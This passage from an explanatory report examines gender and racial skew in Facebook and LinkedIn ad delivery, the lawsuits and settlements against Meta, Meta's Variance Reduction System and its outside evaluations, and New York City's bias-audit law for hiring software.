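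Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw each ad. LinkedIn didn't, so the researchers uploaded lists of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the rest, then inferred viewers' sex from their location. Ali and colleagues had inferred race in much the same way. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts.

### Results on Facebook and LinkedIn

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in each job category the gender skew was in the same direction as in the employers' existing workforces. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. For the sales jobs, the Z scores were at least 11, compared with a significance threshold of 1.96.

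A platform might blame the advertiser for skew under the conversions goal, since the advertiser asked for people likely to respond. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the reach goal, which is meant to show the ad to as many people in the audience as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in all three tests for software engineers and in two of three for each of the other jobs. An employer's choice of goal thus seems to increase the skew, but Facebook produced some of it even when the advertiser had expressed no preference about who responded.

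On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was one of the sales tests, with a Z of 2.15, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the skew. Chance could easily explain this result, because nine independent tests of a neutral system at a 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

The counts for one of the LinkedIn audiences show how far the negative result goes.

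| Ad on LinkedIn | Shown to men | Shown to women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54% |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 53% |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53% |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 52% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 46% |

The software ads reached nearly identical audiences, and the jewelry ad reached a smaller share of women than the car ad, the reverse of the pattern in those industries. The driver ads differed in the expected direction by about five percentage points, but Z was only about 1.6. With so few viewers, only a gap of more than about 6.5 points would have been significant. The test could therefore have detected a large skew on LinkedIn but might have missed a modest one.

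LinkedIn also withheld the location of viewers in counties where two or fewer people had seen an ad. This removed 31% to 44% of the impressions in that audience, and the researchers had to assume that the missing viewers resembled the rest.

LinkedIn's auction also takes predicted engagement into account, but the same ads didn't produce anything like the pattern seen on Facebook. Selling job ads by auction therefore doesn't seem to make strong skew inevitable. The experiment can't show what LinkedIn did differently, and it tested only three kinds of job.

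### Pairs of colleges

The same researchers later applied the method to race and education. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges spend heavily on advertising, and critics have accused them of aiming it at racial minorities. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) asked whether Meta would show ads for the two kinds of college to different audiences when the advertiser targeted Black and white users equally.

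To make the colleges comparable, the researchers chose ones that admitted about half of their applicants or more, so that few users would be unqualified for either. All of them offered part-time degrees online, so where a student lived mattered less. All had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta, so the system had data about them.

| For-profit college | Black / white students | Public college | Black / white students |
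|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% / 13% | Colorado State University | 7% / 64% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% / 26% | Fort Hays State University | 2% / 50% |
| Monroe College | 42% / 3% | Arizona State University | 7% / 58% |

Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. As in Ali and colleagues' housing experiment, the researchers inferred race from region and ran every pair twice, reversing the regions the second time. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024, each for 24 hours on a $50 budget. The goal was visits to the college's website.

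The first round used neutral ads, in which both colleges in a pair had the same headline apart from the name, and a picture of a campus or a logo. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The difference was not significant in one of the two tests of American InterContinental, which has the smallest share of Black students of the three for-profit colleges.

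The researchers used a weaker standard of proof than Ali and colleagues had. They tested only for skew in the predicted direction and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, compared with 1% in the earlier study. But their conclusions held after a correction for running several tests at once. All six tests also leaned in the predicted direction, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the tests were independent and the system were neutral.

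The effect was moderate. In one test, the audience was 54% Black for the for-profit college's ad and 47% Black for the public college's. The ratio of a Black user's chance of seeing the ad to a white user's was therefore about 1.35 times as high for the for-profit college as for the public one. Between the taxi and lumber ads in the 2019 study, this ratio differed by a factor of nearly eight.

In the second round, the researchers picked one typical ad for each from those the colleges had run. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often than white ones, and the public colleges' ads showed white faces more often. The gaps widened and were significant for all three pairs. In one test, the audiences were 55% and 42% Black, which raises the relative chance from 1.35 to about 1.6. The advertiser shares responsibility here because it chose the picture, but it may not have known the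 picture would affect who saw the ad.

In a final round, Imana and colleagues replaced the for-profit colleges with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for each university's ad than for the paired public college's ad, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. In one DeVry test, the shares were 52% for DeVry and 44% for the public college. Because the platform chooses who sees an ad, a college that stopped aiming its marketing at Black students could still reach a disproportionately Black audience.

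### What pairing leaves open about interest

Like the earlier paired tests, these rule out targeting and competition as explanations for the skew. Qualifications can't explain much of it either, unless the requirements differed in a way the researchers overlooked.

Two employers can offer equivalent jobs and still appeal to different people. Women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. Black users may be more likely to know someone who attended Strayer, and Imana and colleagues acknowledge that ties to former students and familiarity with a college's name could have affected their results. They tried to limit these effects by avoiding elite colleges and choosing audiences in states with no particular link to the colleges. Even so, Facebook may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that women would respond more to Instacart and Black users more to Strayer.

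To settle the question, someone would have to show the ads to randomly chosen users and compare how often each group responded. The platform decides who sees the ads, so it could do this easily, but an outside advertiser can't.

One anecdote suggests that predictions of interest can be badly wrong. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Meta, cites ProPublica's reporting on an ad for an internship at the Muslim Public Affairs Council. The ad pictured young men and women, and its audience was 73% male, although far more women than men apply for the internship. A single ad without a matched ad for comparison proves little, because competition among advertisers could have caused the skew, but it does show that delivery can favor the gender that applies less often.

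Even accurate predictions may not justify the skew. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform's interest in engagement is not a job qualification, so skew that serves only engagement may still be unlawful. Users' interests also depend on what they have been shown before. Meta made a similar point in a 2023 report quoted in the complaint, acknowledging that people's preferences may reflect past injustice that limited their opportunities, and that personalized systems can carry that injustice forward.

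The objection is therefore weaker for jobs than for cosmetics. A woman who never sees an ad for a driving job may not learn that the job exists, and her low predicted interest is weak evidence that she would have turned it down.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Global Witness, a campaign group, ran simpler tests in Europe. In 2021 it bought Facebook ads for real vacancies in Britain and asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the country. The audience was 96% male for the mechanic ad, 75% male for the pilot ad, 95% female for the nursery nurse ad, and 77% female for the psychologist ad. The group later ran similar tests in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, and worked with women's organizations there to bring complaints against Meta.

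The qualification objection applies fully to these tests because they compare different occupations, and far more men than women have trained as mechanics. This makes them weaker scientific evidence than the paired tests, but they were useful under European equality law because of how it divides the burden of proof. A complainant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the company, which has the data needed to explain the skew, must then show that it did not discriminate. In cases of indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage, the company can also defend the practice as a justified way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

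The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's Irish company had unlawfully distinguished between men and women when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The institute found that the delivery figures were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had not rebutted. The institute's judgments are not binding, so it could not order Meta to change the system.

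On October 10, 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, similarly concluded that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treated users differently by sex and amounted to indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta correct the system and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Like the Dutch institute, it cannot impose changes.

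Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options. In 2023, it had responded to Global Witness's findings by pointing out that it restricts how advertisers can target job ads. That reply concerns advertisers' choices, whereas both equality bodies were judging who the ads were delivered to. Global Witness had targeted men and women equally, so tighter limits on targeting would not have changed its results.

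### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The college study led to a lawsuit. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the local Superior Court on February 11, 2025. The complaint alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Most of its evidence on college ads comes from Imana and colleagues' experiments.

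The complaint relies on two local laws. Under the D.C. Human Rights Act, it argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, which include businesses serving the public, and that they deny Black users equal enjoyment of a service. It alleges both that Meta chooses viewers at least partly by race or proxies for race, and that a neutral algorithm has an unequal effect. Under the city's consumer protection law, it alleges that Meta misleads users by saying it matches ads to them by relevance and value.

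The researchers measured a difference in delivery and attributed it to Meta's algorithm, but they could not see whether the algorithm used race or a proxy for it. The Equal Rights Center tries to fill this gap by describing data from which Meta could infer race, such as photos, group memberships and information from other websites. It alleges, for example, that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded what students clicked about their ethnicity. The complaint argues that Meta could have used race, but does not show that it did.

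On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's request to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would support a claim, so the order contains no finding that Meta discriminated.

Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had not identified consumers who could have sued for themselves. It added that the complaint did not say how many Black users in the District had received for-profit college ads, or how many had then attended such colleges and fared worse as a result. This fairly described how the study fell short of an end-to-end evaluation, since the researchers measured who saw the ads but not who enrolled or what happened to them. Judge Williams held that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were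 a sufficiently specific class, and that Meta's point about harm did not affect whether the suit could begin.

Meta also wanted the court to apply a narrower part of the Human Rights Act, which forbids ads indicating that a business will refuse or withhold service from some people. None of the college ads indicated this. The judge found the provision irrelevant because the complaint was about how Meta distributed the ads, not their wording.

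On unequal effects, Meta argued that the complaint showed neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparity. As under Title VII, a plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. This helped the Equal Rights Center because ad delivery is a single practice that one company controls. Judge Williams accepted the use of the algorithm as the practice and the difference in who saw the ads as the disparity. Meta's objection that the complaint identified no misleading statements also failed, because the complaint listed several.

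Meta's last argument was that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, applied because the colleges had written the ads. The judge held that this protection covers only harm that originates in the content. The alleged harm came from Meta's decision about whom to show the ads to, and the same ad could be harmless or discriminatory depending on that decision. She therefore treated the algorithm as Meta's own conduct.

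The ruling could matter beyond education. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* calls it a model for using state laws to protect civil rights when companies use AI, though its author once worked for the legal group leading the case. State and local laws are becoming more important for such claims as federal agencies abandon rules based on unequal effects. But the ruling is one trial court's reading of the District's unusually broad statutes, and it does not bind other courts.

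The order required Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, and both sides to propose a schedule by September 2. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, listed the case as ongoing that September. The entry records no later filings, so it does not show the case's status in 2026.

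## Two settlements that changed one part of Facebook's ad system

Before the Equal Rights Center sued over college ads, two settlements had changed how Facebook handled some other kinds of ad, each dealing mainly with one stage of the system. The 2019 settlement limited how advertisers could choose an audience for housing, job and credit ads. The 2022 settlement required Meta to correct the delivery of housing ads. Outside researchers tested the system after each change, and their results are fairly direct evidence of what repairing one stage can achieve.

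### The 2019 settlement on targeting

In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and real estate brokers exclude members of protected groups from seeing their ads. Under a settlement reached a year later, advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit could no longer target users by age, sex or ZIP code, or by interests that seemed to describe a protected group. Any area they targeted had to have a radius of at least 15 miles, according to *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta's own account of the changes.

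The settlement also covered a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives Facebook a list of people, such as its current customers, and the tool finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. The advertiser can ask for an audience of 1% to 10% of a country's population. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook rebuilt the tool to ignore several fields in users' profiles, including age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school and ZIP code. It named the new version Special Ad Audiences.

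In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the rebuilt tool produced less skewed audiences. They drew lists of 10,000 people from the voter records of New York and North Carolina, so they knew the make-up of each list, and gave the same lists to both tools. To measure the sex and age of each resulting audience, they targeted it with a plain ad for Google's search page and read Facebook's report of who saw the ad.

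For race, the researchers used the size estimates that Facebook gives advertisers before an ad runs. In one case, Facebook estimated that it could reach 397,000 people in an audience built from white voters. When the researchers excluded a separate list of white voters, the estimate fell by 37,000. Facebook could reach 81,000 people on that list, so the audience contained about 46% of them. The researchers then compared this share with the one for a similar list of Black voters.

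| List given to the tool | Measure | Original tool | Rebuilt tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | Men among people shown the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| All women | Women among people shown the ad | about 96% | about 91% |
| All Black | Share of known Black voters / white voters in the audience | 61% / 16% | 62% / 12% |
| All white | Share of known Black voters / white voters in the audience | 17% / 42% | 10% / 36% |

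Removing sex from the inputs barely changed the sex ratio. The results for age were similar. Both tools turned a list of voters aged 18 to 24 into an audience with an average age of about 22. On race, the rebuilt tool was slightly more selective than the original in the comparison shown here. When it started from a list of Black voters, its audience included known Black voters at five times the rate of known white voters. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists of each race, its skew was slightly smaller than the original's. The racial results are less certain than the others because most people in these audiences did not appear on the voter lists, so the researchers could not tell their race.

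Sapiezynski and colleagues also tried the tool as an employer might. They guessed email addresses ending in "@fb.com" until Facebook had matched 11,000 of them to users, presumably its own employees, and then asked for a Special Ad Audience of similar people. When they showed that audience a generic job ad, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% when the tool started from random phone numbers. An employer could therefore use a tool designed to prevent discrimination and still advertise mainly to people who resembled its existing staff.

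### How other data stand in for sex or race

The rebuilt tool didn't have data on users' sex, but it still had data on their online behavior. Suppose that 60% of men and 30% of women follow a page. On an all-male list, 60% of people follow it, compared with 45% of users in general, so the tool learns to favor followers. One page is only a weak signal of sex, because a third of its followers are women.

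Now suppose there are five such pages, and that a man who follows one is no more likely than other men to follow the rest, and likewise for women. About 7.8% of men follow all five pages (0.6⁵), but only 0.24% of women do, so an audience of people who follow all five would be 97% male. About 4% of all users follow all five, which is more than enough to fill an audience of 1% of the population. A real system can combine hundreds or thousands of signals, so it can reproduce the sex ratio of a list even if no single signal predicts anyone's sex well.

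This is a problem for rules that examine a model's inputs one at a time. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which handles complaints of housing discrimination, proposed a defense for companies accused of using a discriminatory model. A company could show that its inputs did not rely on substitutes or close proxies for protected traits, and that the model predicted something legitimate. All five pages in the example might pass that test. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed HUD's approach was flawed. Facebook had removed the fields it agreed to remove, and they did not accuse it of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement.

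The settlement also did not change ad delivery. The researchers ran two job ads to a Special Ad Audience built from random users, which they expected to be roughly balanced by sex. The ad for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 72% female, and the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence reached one that was 66% male. Ali and colleagues had found similar results with ordinary audiences.

### The 2022 settlement on delivery

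HUD had charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, the same month as the first settlement. Unlike that settlement, HUD's case covered ad delivery as well as targeting. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge, and on June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a proposed settlement together. The lawsuit was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

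Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. The more important terms of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and to build a "Variance Reduction System". The system was meant to make the mix of sexes and races among people who saw a housing ad closer to the mix among people eligible to see it. The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets, which they did in January 2023 after a short extension.

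The settlement covered only housing ads, but Meta said it would also apply the system to job and credit ads. It dropped Special Ad Audiences for those ads too, citing concerns that advertisers might use the audiences to get around its anti-discrimination rules.

### Measuring the gap

The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the ad's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw, because a heavy user gives Meta more chances to show the ad. A group's share of this weighted total is its eligible ratio. Meta estimates the ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users per ad.

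A group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions the ad actually received. Meta's "variance" is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

It is unrelated to the statistical quantity of the same name. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race, with four racial groups. Suppose an ad for an apartment has these ratios:

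| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Black | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 28 points, and the variance is half of that, 14%. Halving the sum avoids counting each misallocated impression twice, once for the group that received too many and once for the group that received too few. For the ratios to match, 14 of every 100 impressions would have to move from one group to another. Here, 12 would move from Black users to white users and 2 from Black users to Hispanic users.

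Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method uses census data to calculate how likely a person with a given surname and ZIP code is to belong to each racial group. If the probability for one group is at least 50%, Meta counts the person in that group. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

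### Adjusting the bids

When an ad starts running, the system leaves it alone for a set number of impressions and then measures the variance. From then on, it can change the ad's chance of winning each auction, and it measures again after every further batch. The adjustment is a multiplier on the part of the ad's score that reflects its value to the advertiser:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate × multiplier + quality score

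In the simplified auction described earlier, a job ad worth 1.0 cent lost a woman's slot to a retailer's ad worth 1.5 cents. A multiplier of 1.6 would raise the job ad's value to 1.6 cents, so it would win the slot without any change to the employer's bid or the prediction about the woman.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, describes the system in detail. For each possible viewer, a program called a controller receives a numerical summary of the person's past activity and a signal showing which groups have received too few or too many of the ad's impressions so far. It then determines whether to raise the bid. Separate controllers handle sex and race, and the system raises the bid only if both controllers output an increase. Meta set the bid multiplier high enough to bring a housing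 ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. One version of the system also lowers bids, by enough to push the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The controller doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race, so it has to rely on behavior. Meta trained it on simulated auctions in which it raised bids at random. The controller gained points for impressions that went to underserved groups and lost points for those that went to overserved ones, but it received only the total score for each batch. Over many batches, it could learn which patterns of activity were more common in which group. Correlations between behavior and demographic traits let Special Ad Audiences reproduce a skewed list, and the same correlations help this system correct a skew. Meta acknowledges that its activity summaries probably correlate with demographic traits to some extent.

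The system also responds to variance in the same way regardless of its cause, whether men are seeing more of an ad because women cost more to reach, because the prediction model favors men, or by chance. This makes it more robust than removing inputs, because it acts on the result and nobody has to find the source of the skew first.

In a two-week test on the live platform, Timmaraju and colleagues compared housing ads with and without the system, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions. The version that could raise and lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Variance is harder to reduce for race, presumably partly because the system has to balance four groups and estimate who belongs to each.

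### The targets

The agreed targets set the share of housing ads that must have a low variance, a share called coverage in the settlement. Separate targets apply to sex and race, to variances of up to 10% and up to 5%, and to ads with at least 300 impressions and those with more than 1,000. The last two columns below compare the targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

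| Impressions per ad | Trait | Variance no higher than | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
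| More than 1,000 | Race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A 10% variance threshold is looser than the four-fifths rule used in employment. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, an ad that gives 60% of its impressions to men has a variance of exactly 10% and passes, even though women see it at only two-thirds of men's rate. The 5% threshold is closer to the four-fifths rule, because a split of 55% to 45% gives a ratio of 0.82.

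The measure is even less sensitive to small groups. If Hispanic users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience but receive none of its impressions, and the other groups receive impressions in proportion to their size, the variance is again 10%. So the ad passes even though its impact ratio for Hispanic users is zero.

Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system also ignores other protected traits, such as disability and national origin, as well as combinations of traits. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance for both sex and race.

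### What the outside reviewer could check

Under the settlement, an independent reviewer had to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid for the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

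For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse the ad's eligible and actual impressions, broken down by sex and estimated race, and the variances it had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, and all exceeded the targets.

This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly on its own totals. To test how Meta produced such totals, Guidehouse needed data on individual users, which it didn't have for the reporting period, so it invented ten days of ad delivery data and compared Meta's processing of that data with its own. Their counts of people in each racial group differed by at most 0.02%. The results were more sensitive to the method of estimating race. When Guidehouse raised the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 60%, the share of the invented ads with a variance of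 up to 10% rose by about two percentage points, and the share with a variance of up to 5% fell by about the same amount. Guidehouse considered the 50% threshold reasonable because it is common practice.

Guidehouse also found that Meta left some impressions out of the calculations, for example when it didn't know a user's sex or ZIP code. For 1.67% of ads, the impression counts for sex and race differed by more than 20%. Guidehouse calculated that Meta would still have met the targets if all these ads had failed.

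The reviewer could do little to check whether the impressions Meta reported matched those it delivered. The reviewer ran no ads of its own and received no information on what the system cost advertisers. The agreement entitled it to the information it needed to verify the targets, so its job didn't include questions the targets didn't cover, such as how many people saw the ads.

### An independent test with paired ads

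Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first fully independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They used pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were not about housing, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. Two were for products likely to produce a skew: a hair product associated with Black women, and golf, associated with white men. The others were for two universities, insurance and a financial product.

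Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 people in each combination of race (Black or white) and sex. The researchers tested each of the six ads for skew by race and by sex on three audiences, which made 36 paired experiments.

The system succeeded on the measure used in the settlement. Without it, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests of race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. In the tests of sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 without the system.

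Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them using the average make-up of the audiences for the ads that had the system switched on, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, since those ads are bound to be close to their own average. But an independent estimate was similar. Meta tells advertisers roughly how many people on an uploaded list it has matched to accounts, and from those figures the researchers calculated that the matched users were 43% Black and 45% male.

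The system had much less effect on job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again, this time declaring it as a job ad or a credit ad.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Credit or job | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit versions was about 13% to 18%, measured against the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. This is above the 10% limit used for housing. The test shows that Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit ads, which had no legally binding targets, can be much weaker than the version Meta had to provide for housing. It involved only one ad and three audiences, so it can't show how the system performs on job ads in general.

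### Fewer people for the same money

With the system switched on, mean reach fell by 9.82% across the 36 experiments, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. These are largely two measures of the same effect, because spending a fixed budget on fewer people raises the cost per person. Meta had said only that changing the multiplier doesn't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on the competing ads.

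In four of the six experiments with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Baumann and colleagues had predicted from simulations that fairness rules could have this effect in advertising.

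Several features of the experiments limit these results. The researchers showed the two ads in each pair to different audiences so that the ads wouldn't compete with each other, but the ads may therefore have faced different rival advertisers. Unlike in the college study, the researchers did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed, partly to save money. All the ads were small, and Meta expects the system to work less well on small ads because it has fewer chances to measure and adjust. The effects on a landlord's large campaign could be better or worse.

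Declaring an ad as housing may also affect more than whether the Variance Reduction System applies. Meta says it removes data that could identify protected traits from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. The removal might make predictions less accurate, which could account for some of the extra cost. It probably doesn't explain the drop in racial variance, because the job and credit ads, which Meta says are also subject to the removal, remained nearly as skewed as the undeclared ads.

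### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues also identify gaps in the settlement, one of which is that variance counts impressions instead of people. Suppose a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, so each sex gets half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach instead.

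The targets also give every ad the same weight, regardless of how many impressions it has. Meta has to keep the racial variance at or below 10% for 81% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, so the other 19% can exceed it. Imana and colleagues estimated how much advertising could fall into that 19% from a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected if it exempted those ads, whereas exempting ads at random would leave only about 19% of impressions uncorrected.

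This calculation shows what the terms permit, and the researchers don't claim that Meta did this. It also assumes that spending on housing ads is as concentrated as spending on political ads. The evidence suggests that Meta does not favor small ads in this way. Guidehouse's figures show higher coverage on every measure for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the full set, as one would expect if the system works better when it has more chances to adjust. But an average for all ads above 1,000 impressions could hide failures among the few with millions. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

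Finally, the terms do not limit levelling down. Suppose men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions from men and 400 from women. Its variance is 10%. Meta could reduce this to zero by showing the ad to women 100 more times and to men 100 fewer, or by cutting men's impressions to 400 and leaving women's unchanged. Under the settlement, these two results count as equally good. Imana and colleagues recommend a rule that the total number of impressions must not fall, which would exclude the second.

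### Splitting the budget

To test whether the extra cost was unavoidable, the researchers tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They made 36 such comparisons, using the same six ads.

In the large majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. Imana and colleagues conclude that the loss of reach comes from how Meta built its system, and that balanced delivery doesn't require it. It is less clear why the split budget did better. Each small campaign may have been able to find the people in its own group who were cheapest to reach, while Meta's system has to outbid other advertisers for people it only estimates to be in an underserved group.

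Equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure. If women cost twice as much to reach as men, $10 spent on each will reach half as many women as men. The researchers therefore present the method as evidence that something better is possible, not as a finished solution.

It would also be hard for most advertisers to use. The researchers knew the race and sex of everyone on their lists, which a landlord usually doesn't, and the 2019 rules prevent housing advertisers from targeting by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes. But its current system uses those estimates only in aggregate. Splitting a budget by race would require Meta to assign individual users to racial groups, which Meta says it has tried to avoid on the advice of privacy and civil rights experts. Meta also notes that using such traits directly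 may be illegal, even to make outcomes more equal.

### Skew that enters before delivery

The Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people its targeting selected, so it preserves any skew in the targeting. In the paired experiments, the researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the audiences were about 43% Black. The system then steered the housing-declared ads toward roughly that share. Likewise, if a landlord uploaded a list of past tenants that was 90% white, the system would steer the ad toward an audience that was about 90% white, and an ad that reached such an audience would count as having almost no variance.

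Meta argues that this baseline is justified because the 2019 rules already restrict targeting, and says the government agreed to it. Its main reservation is that the baseline ignores differences in users' interests, so balanced delivery could displace ads for opportunities that some users would prefer. Meta leaves open whether a fair system should account for these differences. It also warns that advertisers may move to platforms without these safeguards.

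As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket showed no filings since January 2023, and therefore no request to change the terms. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026.

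## New York City's audits of hiring software

Meta's settlements dealt with who sees an ad, while New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates a later stage of hiring, the software that sorts people after they apply. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

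### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

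Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample, while the other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit.

The law also defines a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific position. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that an employer therefore needs no audit for software that scans a resume bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. Software can determine who hears about a job without triggering the law, even if the employer runs it.

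The employer is responsible for the audit. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, although it may hire an auditor and share the results with its customers. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

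An employer can publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no passing score. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio using the method in the federal Guidelines. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

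The categories come from the annual reports that employers send to the EEOC. Since the EEOC has proposed ending those reports, the city may eventually have to define the categories itself.

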